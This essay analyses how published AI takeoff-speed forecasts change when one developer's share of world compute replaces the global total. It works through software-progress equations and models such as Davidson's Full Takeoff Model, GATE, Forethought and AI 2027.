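Suppose effective compute must grow by four orders of magnitude between the start and end of takeoff. If software becomes three times as efficient each year and the world's compute grows 2.25x a year, as Dean forecast, effective compute grows 6.75x a year and takeoff lasts 4 / log₁₀(6.75) = 4.8 years. A developer with 15% of the chips has 6.7 times less compute than a developer with all of them, which is about one year's growth. It therefore starts and finishes takeoff about a year later, and its takeoff still lasts 4.8 years.

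A rising share does shorten takeoff. If the developer's compute grows 3.4x a year, as Dean projected for the leading company, effective compute grows 10.2x a year and the gap takes 4.0 years to cross. That is ten months shorter, but it requires the developer's share to rise about fivefold. A developer that starts with 13% of the world's compute would end with 67%, and one that starts with 20% would need slightly more than the world's total. With Epoch AI's more recent growth rates, 4x a year for OpenAI and 3x for the world, the rising share cuts the duration from 4.2 years to 3.7.

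Threefold yearly software growth is a round figure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year. At that rate, the 4.8 and 4.0 years would become 5.3 and 4.3, so a rising share would still shorten the takeoff by about a year.

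A constant share delays the start and end of takeoff equally only if growth is steady. A smaller developer goes through takeoff later, when chip production may be growing more slowly. Suppose growth in the world's compute falls from 2.25x to 1.7x a year partway through the takeoff. A developer that starts a year later gets one year less of the faster growth, which adds about two months to its takeoff.

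The start and end must also depend on the same stock of chips. The *Takeoff speeds report* suggests another possible end point, the year when the world could run 10 billion copies of an AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks. Suppose a modeller uses one developer's compute for the start and the world's for the end, and the number of copies determines when takeoff ends. A 15% share then delays only the start, which shortens a 4.8-year takeoff to 3.8 years.

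### A constant fitted to the world's compute

In a software-only takeoff, a smaller developer can't catch up by waiting for more chips. The usual equation for software progress comes from the economist Chad Jones, who introduced it in 1995 to model productivity. In this equation, a technology's growth rate depends on the research going into it and on how far it has already advanced. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) applies the equation to software.

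Once AI does all the research, the amount of AI labour is proportional to compute multiplied by the efficiency of software. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a similar product to measure the AI research input of a single profit-maximising developer. With this input, the equation becomes

growth rate of A = k × (s × W × A)^λ × A^(−β).

- A is the efficiency of software, which equals 1 when takeoff starts.
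- s × W is the developer's compute, which stays fixed. The fraction that runs AI researchers is also fixed, so k can absorb it.
- λ (lambda) describes the return to doing more research at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the research doubles the pace. If it is 0.5, doubling the research raises the pace by only 41%, for example because researchers duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) describes how quickly improvements get harder to find.
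- k converts research into progress. Theory gives no value for it, so the modeller chooses one that reproduces an observed rate of progress.

The share enters only through s^λ, which multiplies the growth rate by the same amount at every level of software. If λ and β differ, improving software by a factor of G takes

duration = (1 − G^(β−λ)) / ((λ − β) × k × (s × W)^λ).

If the modeller fits k to the world's compute and then replaces W with s × W without refitting k, the takeoff takes s^(−λ) times as long. With a 15% share and λ = 0.5, it takes 0.15^(−0.5) ≈ 2.6 times as long.

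This ratio is the same whether progress speeds up or slows down. Suppose software has to improve 1,000-fold and would at first double about once a month on the whole world's compute. With β = 0.25, progress accelerates, and the improvement takes 4.7 months on the world's compute or 12 months on 15% of it. With β = 0.75, progress slows, and the same improvement takes 27 months or 5.7 years. A ceiling on software wouldn't change the ratio either, if the slowdown near the ceiling depends only on A. Davidson and Houlden, whose model has such a ceiling, find that doubling the initial speed makes the whole software explosion happen twice as fast.

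Whether progress accelerates depends on whether λ is larger than β, so a bigger constant share can't turn a slowing takeoff into an accelerating one. Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition, based on how strongly each part of the feedback loop responds to the others. They tentatively estimate that progress would accelerate without more human labour or compute only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results, raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual increase per point since coding agents appeared is 9%, though they think it has been rising.

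The penalty for a small share comes from holding hardware fixed. Erdil and colleagues show that when research inputs and software both grow exponentially, software's growth rate is proportional to that of the inputs. A constant share doesn't affect how fast inputs grow, so a small developer's software would eventually improve as fast as a large developer's, though from a lower level. That is why the training-threshold example could use threefold software growth for both developers. If the smaller one relied only on its own research, its lower level of software would delay its takeoff by more than a year, but the delay would still apply to both the start and the end.

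The software constant in *GATE* describes the whole field, because Epoch AI calculated it from the pay of all the world's AI researchers. If a user kept that constant and entered only 15% of the spending, software would at first improve by 54% a year instead of 70%. The fall is small because the exponent on spending is only 0.14.

### How large λ is

Erdil and colleagues' best estimate of λ is 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08, and comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured research input by the number of tests the project ran each day, so the estimate is closer to a return on experiments than to a return on researchers. This makes it more relevant to compute, although chess programs are far simpler than leading AI models. Developers may also have run more tests when they had promising ideas, which would bias the estimate.

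*GATE* treats roughly the same number, 0.4, as a return on human labour, and multiplies it by 0.35 to convert labour into spending, which gives 0.14. One of the model's tables lists 0.0625 instead, but only 0.14 is consistent with the published constant.

Estimates for other fields are much less informative. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues give a median of 1.41 and a 90% interval from 0.29 to 6.0. They had only one figure for total progress, so the result depends heavily on their starting assumptions. For US productivity, their estimate is 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, and they couldn't rule out that their measure of research had no effect.

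Steady growth makes λ especially hard to estimate. If research and technology both grow at constant rates, we can estimate only the ratio of λ to β, not each value separately. In the American data the two series have a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of observations are about as useful as three for separating λ from β.

Older studies listed in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), many of which measure output in patents, give exponents on research input between 0.10 and 0.56. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6 and say they know of no good evidence for its value. A λ of 0.5 is therefore only a convenient middle value, and the penalty for a small share varies widely around it:

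| λ | 5% share | 15% share | 30% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 times as long | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.4 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 20 | 6.7 | 3.3 |

Even with the right λ, these figures probably overstate the penalty. A k fitted to the world total includes the waste from firms repeating one another's experiments, so a single developer should get more progress from each chip than that k implies.

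### A constant fitted to one firm's progress

A modeller can instead choose k so that the equation reproduces the progress one developer makes with its own compute. If the developer's software improves at a rate g when A = 1, then

k = g / (s × W)^λ.

Putting this value back into the equation gives

growth rate of A = g × A^(λ−β).

The expression no longer contains s or W. To match the same observed rate of progress, a model that counts only a developer's 15% of the world's compute needs a k 2.6 times as large as the k fitted to the world total, and this exactly cancels the 2.6-fold slowdown. A mistake in estimating the share doesn't change the duration either. If the developer really had 10%, only the modeller's k would be wrong, because it would be too low. Choosing an initial pace, as Davidson and Houlden do, has this effect.

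The cancellation requires the share to stay constant from the time the modeller measures progress until the end of takeoff. Suppose a developer had 13% of the world's compute when the modeller fitted k, and has 26% when takeoff begins. With λ = 0.5, its research goes 1.41 times as fast as it would with a constant share, and takeoff is 29% shorter. Growth in the share during takeoff matters less if takeoff is short. If takeoff would last a year at a steady pace with a constant share, a developer whose share rises by a third over the year would finish in about 11 months.

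### AI researchers and their experiments

So far the only research input has been AI labour, but AI researchers also need compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine labour and experimental compute in a function F, which gives a single firm's research effort.

Their function has constant returns to scale, which means that halving every input halves the output. If a smaller developer has a fraction s of both inputs, then

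F(s × experiment compute, s × AI labour) = s × F(experiment compute, AI labour).

Raising this to the power λ gives s^λ again. The result holds whether AI labour can make up for a shortage of experiments easily or not at all. A severe shortage of experiment compute may slow every developer's takeoff, but a takeoff on 15% of the compute still takes 2.6 times as long as one on all of it. If the modeller refits k to the firm's own progress, the share cancels as before.

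How well one input can replace the other does matter if the modeller reduces only one of them. Davidson's formula for compute bottlenecks, with its substitution parameter ρ, shows the difference. Take a developer with 900 times today's research labour and reduce its inputs to 15%:

| Reduced to 15% | Remaining research effort if ρ = 0 | Remaining research effort if ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment compute only | 39% | 16% |
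| AI labour only | 39% | 84% |
| Both | 15% | 15% |

When labour is plentiful and can't easily replace experiments, losing most of the labour does little harm, while losing most of the experiment compute is almost as bad as losing both.

In the equation that Davidson and Houlden use, C covers only experiment compute, and the compute that runs the AI researchers is included in the constant, so it is easy to reduce only C by accident. With their median values and no refitting, cutting only C to 15% makes takeoff start out 1.8 times slower. Cutting both to 15% makes it start out 3.1 times slower.

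The slowdown also depends on how much weight each input gets. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a similar equation for technology in general and gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7, based on the labour share of American research spending. With those weights and λ = 0.5, cutting labour alone to 15% slows progress by a factor of 1.9, while cutting the physical inputs alone to 15% slows it by a factor of 1.3.

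Human researchers can also make the effect of a smaller compute share change during a takeoff. Whitfill and Wu add human labour to AI labour, and a developer with fewer chips doesn't necessarily have fewer staff. Suppose people would at first supply half the labour at a developer with all the world's compute. A developer with the same staff and 15% of the compute would have 57.5% as much labour. If labour were the only input and λ were 0.5, its software would at first improve 76% as fast as the larger developer's. As software got better, AI would supply nearly all the labour at both developers, and the figure would fall towards 39%, which is what it would be with no human labour.

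Whitfill and Wu also try a version in which only experiments close to the size of a leading model count. The number of such experiments is the developer's research compute divided by its training compute, adjusted for how well smaller experiments predict the results of larger ones. If a developer has 15% of the world's compute for both uses, it can run as many of these experiments as before, and only its AI labour is smaller. When labour is abundant and can't replace experiments, the share has almost no effect on duration, even if the modeller keeps a k fitted to the world. But a small developer may have to train models as large as its rivals' to stay competitive. Its research compute would then fall to 15% while its training compute stayed the same, so it could run only 15% as many large experiments.

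The data don't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu have 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When they count compute, their elasticity of substitution is 2.58, and a value above 1 means the inputs replace each other fairly easily. When they count large experiments, it is −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also had to assume that every firm always spent a third as much compute on research as on training. This in effect holds the number of large experiments constant, although they wanted to measure the influence of that number.

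### What a firm learns from others

Fitting k to one firm's progress and compute assumes that the progress came from the firm's own research, but real developers also use outside ideas. Whitfill and Wu make the same assumption in their equation, where a firm's algorithms improve only through its own compute and labour.

Erdil and colleagues describe the same difficulty with chess programs, where one could count either the people working on the leading programs or every researcher in the world who works on game-playing software.

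Let q be the fraction of outside research that helped the firm while the modeller was measuring its progress. If research is proportional to compute, the firm benefited from a fraction

s + q × (1 − s)

of the world's research, although the modeller counted only s. This makes no difference if other developers speed up at the same rate and continue to share as much as before, because the larger fraction is also constant and cancels.

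It does make a difference if one developer automates its research and leaves the others far behind. Their ideas then add little to its own, but the k fitted earlier credits the firm's chips with progress that came from outside. Its takeoff will last

((s + q × (1 − s)) / s)^λ

times as long as the model predicts. For a 15% share and λ = 0.5, the results are:

| Outside research that had reached the firm (q) | Actual duration compared with prediction |
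|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 times as long |
| 10% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 100% | 2.6 |

If q is zero, the firm made all its own progress and the refitted model is right. If q is 100%, the firm had been drawing on the whole world's research, and relying on only its own 15% restores the full 2.6-fold penalty.

High values of q are implausible when W includes every AI chip, because many of those chips aren't used for AI research. Suppose that all the useful research came from the five best-resourced developers, and that each devoted the same fraction of its compute to research and shared all its findings with the others. Assuming a one-quarter installation lag, OpenAI had 11% of the world's compute at the end of 2025 and the five together had 38%. If OpenAI then had to rely on its own research, its takeoff would last (38/11)^0.5 = 1.9 times as long as a model fitted to its own compute would predict.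 The error would be smaller if the developers shared less.

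## Which published takeoff durations would change most?

Counting one firm's compute instead of the world's would most change the durations from the Full Takeoff Model, the simulation behind Davidson's compute-centric framework. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives both the time from 20% to 100% automation of cognitive tasks and the time from AGI (AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a professional) to superintelligence.

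The table assumes that the developer uses a fixed 10% to 20% of the world's AI compute and that the models' constants are not refitted. The changes in the last column are inferred from published equations and settings, not from running the models' code.

| Model | Headline | Compute for training | Compute for research | Compute for running AIs | Where s appears | What the constants fit | Change in duration |
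|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model, 20% to 100% | About 3 years | A fraction of the world's | World | World | Hidden in that fraction | The whole field | 6% to 29% longer, or somewhat more |
| Full Takeoff Model, AGI to superintelligence | Under 1 year | A fraction of the world's | World | World | Hidden in that fraction | The whole field | Up to 2.2 to 3.2 times as long |
| GATE | AGI in 2034 (a date) | World | None (uses spending) | World | Nowhere | The whole field | About 5% longer |
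| AI Futures Model | Median of about 5 years | Leading project | Leading project | Leading project | Inside the compute series | Past progress and judgement | None if the series is right |
| Forethought | 57% chance of 3 years' progress in one | Fixed | Fixed, no owner given | Fixed, no owner given | Nowhere | One firm's speed-up, the field's r | None, unless the firm's r differs |
| AI 2027 | About 1 year | One developer, fixed | One developer, as ratios | One developer | Nowhere | Judgement about one firm | None |

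### How the Full Takeoff Model gets to three years

Davidson's best guess is that training AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can readily do 20% of tasks. He thinks this effective-compute gap could plausibly be anywhere from 10-fold to 100-million-fold. The evidence is indirect. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which suggests it is about 100,000-fold. Extrapolating from the link between brain size and IQ suggests about 100-fold.

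How fast the largest training run crosses the gap depends on software, the computing power a dollar buys, and spending. Davidson expects investment to surge once investors and governments "wake up" to the value of AI. His best guess is that this happens when AI can automate 6% of tasks. Global spending on chips then doubles about every three years. The largest run also uses a growing fraction of the world's compute until it reaches a cap.

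If AI gave no help with research, effective compute would grow by about 0.7 factors of ten a year at first and 0.4 once the fraction stopped rising. Davidson's simplest version of the model comes to

years of takeoff = (G − F) / 0.4,

where G is the gap and F is the part of it that the developer crosses by raising the fraction, both in factors of ten. With G = 4 and F = 1 the answer is 7.5 years, which he rounds to 8. The full simulation adds bottlenecks that lengthen this to about 12 years, and then lets AI take over part of the research, which cuts it to about 5. Drawing the inputs at random 10,000 times gives a median of 2.9 years, partly because the typical gap in those draws is only 3.3 factors of ten. A tenth of the runs take less than 0.8 years and a tenth take more than 12.5.

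### One developer cannot reach the cap

The *Takeoff speeds report* caps the largest run at about 10% of the computation that the world's chips could perform in a year. Davidson's example is a run that uses 30% of the world's compute for four months. A developer with 15% of the chips would reach only 5% of the annual total if it put all of them into a four-month run, and 2% if it used a more realistic 40% of them.

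A lower cap reduces F. Suppose the largest run takes 1% of the world's yearly total when takeoff begins, so that the published cap leaves room for one factor of ten. Davidson's formula then gives these results:

| Developer share (s) | Cap with all chips on the run | Takeoff | Cap with 40% of chips on the run | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3% | 16% longer | 1.3% | 29% longer |
| 15% | 5% | 10% longer | 2% | 23% longer |
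| 20% | 6.7% | 6% longer | 2.7% | 19% longer |

If AI assistance shortens every case by the same proportion, the median of 2.9 years becomes 3.1 to 3.7 years. The change is modest because the model never assigned the whole world's compute to one run. Some of Davidson's own adjustments are larger. For example, he thinks practical delays that the model leaves out, such as gathering data and moving staff to new work, would make takeoff about 30% longer.

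A lower cap can delay takeoff without changing its duration. If the run reaches its cap before takeoff begins, F is zero whatever the cap is. A lower cap then delays the start and end of takeoff equally, by between 5 months and 2.2 years at a growth rate of 0.4 factors of ten a year.

Fast takeoffs depend much more on the share. If the gap is only two factors of ten, raising the fraction would cover one of them, and takeoff would last 2.5 years even without help from AI. A developer with 15% of the chips would need 30% to 70% longer. Davidson says the simulated takeoffs of less than a year come mostly from runs with a small gap and plenty of room to raise the fraction, or from runs in which AI has already automated much of AI research.

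In his example of an extremely fast takeoff, one big actor buys most of TSMC's or Nvidia's output for a year and uses it to train a model with 100 times the compute of any earlier model. If the world's stock tripled during that year, half of the new chips would be a third of the total, so the developer's share would be well above 20%. A modeller who keeps the share between 10% and 20% therefore has to rule out some of the fastest takeoffs in the published distribution as well as lengthen the median.

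### Research before and after full automation

The research side of the model uses world totals too. After the "wake up", the compute used to run AIs on software research rises quickly to a cap of about 20% of the world's total. A developer with 15% of the world's chips couldn't reach that cap even if it used all of them for this research.

This matters little while people still do part of the work. Davidson combines human and AI research labour in a formula where automating half of all research tasks doubles research effort if the AIs only match human output on each task. With unlimited AIs it rises eightfold and no further, because the tasks left to people hold everything else back. Suppose the world's AIs could supply 1,000 times as much labour as all its human researchers. Cutting the AI labour to 15%, and leaving the human researchers as they are, has these effects:

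| Research tasks automated | Research effort remaining | Pace remaining if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 99% |
| 50% | 91% | 95% |
| 90% | 33% | 58% |
| 100% | 15% | 39% |

Whose chips run the AI researchers therefore makes little difference for most of the period from 20% to 100%, but it matters considerably near the end. As a result, the 6% to 29% above is somewhat too low for a modeller who also limits research to one firm. The calculation leaves out experiments, which the model also runs on the world's chips.

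After full automation, a developer's share of compute has its full effect. With λ = 0.5 and constants fitted to the whole field, a developer with 20% of the compute takes 2.2 times as long to make the same software progress as one with all of it would, and a developer with 10% takes 3.2 times as long. Davidson expects the first doubling of software after AGI to take a month or less. For a developer with 10% to 20% of the compute, one month would become two or three.

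Davidson's headline estimate of under a year might still hold. He calculates that the world could run roughly 10 trillion AGIs by the time anyone trained one, whereas tens of thousands of people work on software for the leading models today. A developer that had 15% of the chips and used a fifth of them for research could run 300 billion. Davidson's argument needs AGI to increase research effort more than tenfold, and 300 billion AGIs would do that unless experiments slowed them down. He also warns that if AGI takes less than 10²⁸ FLOP to train, there may be too few copies to speed up research much. In that case, a developer's small share of the chips would seriously weaken the argument for a takeoff of under a year.

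This part of the forecast also has the weakest support. Davidson says the time from AGI to superintelligence was not his main focus. The AI Futures Project points out that neither the Full Takeoff Model nor GATE claims to be a good model of the period after AI research is fully automated.

### GATE's date moves more than its duration

Replacing the world's training compute with one developer's in GATE would mostly make automation start and finish later, even though GATE seems the model most exposed to this change because it uses the world total. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE reaches AGI in 2034 with its median settings, about nine years after the simulation begins. If AGI here means full automation at the default requirement, the training run has to grow by 8.3 factors of ten in that time, or 0.92 a year on average. Automation starts to rise when the run is still 5.9 factors of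 ten short of that requirement, so by this rough reconstruction the rise takes about 6.4 years.

A developer with 10% to 20% of the world's training compute is 0.7 to 1 orders of magnitude below the world total. At the average pace, it reaches both the start and the end of the rise 9 to 13 months later, so the rise still takes 6.4 years. Cutting research spending to the same share as well would lengthen the rise by only 4% to 6%, to about 6.7 or 6.8 years, because software progress in GATE responds weakly to spending.

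A second correction would reverse the shift to a late date. GATE starts with perhaps a twentieth of the compute the world really had, and correcting this adds 1.3 factors of ten. With both corrections, full automation comes 4 to 8 months earlier than in the published version. GATE's exact figures deserve little weight, so a shift of a few months in either direction means little.

### Models that already describe one developer

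AI 2027's takeoff would still last a year, because that figure doesn't depend on Dean's compute projections. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says the team did most of the compute forecast early and carried it over into the story. He says they could adjust the compute numbers afterwards without changing much else, whereas making takeoff twice as fast or slow would have required a lot of rewriting.

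The AI Futures Model uses the leading project's compute throughout, so there is no world total to replace. Its weak point is how fast that project's share of world compute grows. Over the five years from 2031 to 2035, the project's compute grows about 26-fold by METR's approximation, while the world's stock would grow 14-fold at the 1.7x a year that Dean's assumptions imply. With a constant share, the project would finish with little more than half the compute that METR's approximation gives, which would mainly lengthen the slow takeoffs.

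Forethought's takeoff duration would not change, because its eightfold initial speed-up describes a company that has automated its own researchers. With the medians from Davidson and Houlden, and the limits of software 88 doublings away (their 11 years of progress), their equations produce three years of progress in 7.3 months. If the speed-up had described the whole world's research, both labour and experiment compute would have to be cut to 10% to 20%. That would stretch the duration to between 19 and 29 months, one of the largest changes in the comparison.

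The return parameter r is less certain because it comes from the whole field. If a fast-growing developer's own r were 1 instead of 1.2, three years of progress would take 11.6 months, almost 60% longer. This difference doesn't depend on the amount of compute, but for a single-firm forecast, r is a bigger concern than compute.

### The ranking

With a constant share of 10% to 20% and the published constants, the results rank as follows:

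| Result | Duration | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model, AGI to superintelligence | Up to 2.2 to 3.2 times as long | Superintelligence later by the added time and by any delay to AGI |
| Full Takeoff Model, 20% to 100% | 6% to 29% longer, or somewhat more | End 2 to 10 months later, or start and end both later |
| GATE, start of rising automation to completion | 4% to 6% longer | Start and end 9 to 13 months later from training alone |
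| AI Futures Model | No change unless the share grows differently | No change unless the share grows differently |
| Forethought | No change unless r differs | Gives no date |
| AI 2027 | No change | No change |

GATE falls from near the top to third place when durations are considered separately from dates, because its training total overstates a single developer's compute by the same factor at the start and end of takeoff.

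The Full Takeoff Model's two results are far apart because different inputs limit research before and after full automation. Before it, people are the scarce input and extra AI labour adds little. Afterwards, AI labour is the main input, and a developer with a seventh of the chips has only a seventh of that labour.

Users could test part of this ranking on the website announced in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, where anyone can change the Full Takeoff Model's parameters. The announcement also included an analysis of which parameters matter most. Davidson's list of the seven most important for takeoff speed starts with the compute needed to train AGI, the effective-compute gap and the penalty for doing research in parallel. The list doesn't include a developer's share or the cap on the largest run. This is only weak evidence that the share matters less than those seven,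 because the share is not a separate input in the model and the analysis varied only one parameter at a time. The closest available test of the share's effect would be to lower the cap from 10% to 2%.

The compute needed for AGI affects the 20%-to-100% takeoff time more than one developer's share of compute does. When Davidson lowered the median estimate of that requirement by a factor of 100,000, the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7.

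### What if other laboratories feed the leader?

The strongest objection to counting only one firm's compute is that a leading developer also uses its rivals' ideas, so a share of 10% to 20% understates the research behind its progress.

The objection weakens the top row most. If the five best-resourced developers, which together have about 38% of the world's compute, shared everything, the period from AGI to superintelligence would be at most 1.6 times as long as published, instead of 2.2 to 3.2 times. If those five had also done all the useful research that Davidson fitted his constants to, the period would be the same length as published.

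It also removes the small change in GATE's duration, since a field-wide software constant is right when developers share software ideas. But the delay of 9 to 13 months stays, because rivals' ideas can help the leader but their chips don't make its training run larger. The cap on the largest run in the Full Takeoff Model stays for the same reason. Only a merger, a joint project or a government that pooled the chips would raise it.

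For Forethought and AI 2027, the objection instead casts doubt on the finding of no change. If half of a leader's progress comes from outside and continues at the old pace, Forethought's speed-up falls from 8 to 4.5, and three years of progress take 13 months instead of 7.3. In AI 2027, the speed-ups of 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 become about 3, 13, 126 and 1,000. The three steps of takeoff then take 1.6 years in total, compared with the 0.86 years that the same formula gives for the original speed-ups. Both durations nearly double, a bigger change than the table above shows for the Full Takeoff Model's 20%-to-100% result.

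It is unclear how much of this slowdown AI 2027 already includes. Its forecast defines a speed-up by the company's total algorithmic progress, which should include ideas borrowed from outside it. But Lifland describes the human-only times as how long OpenBrain's own staff would take, and most of the estimated gains come from faster work inside the company.

The slowdown also requires the leader to pull well ahead, and Lifland now considers a close race more likely. In the same interview, he says the team could have foreseen this by guessing that compute would not be very concentrated, because OpenAI's early lead came mostly from using far more compute than its rivals. He would also expect a smaller gap in a close race between what companies have internally and what they release. Rivals that automate their research a few months after the leader would soon produce ideas at the faster pace too.

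A lag of a few months would last for most of the takeoff in Forethought's median case and a good part of it in AI 2027. The leader could spend much of that time waiting for ideas that still arrive at human speed. The same lag would hardly matter in the AI Futures Model's median takeoff, which lasts about five years.
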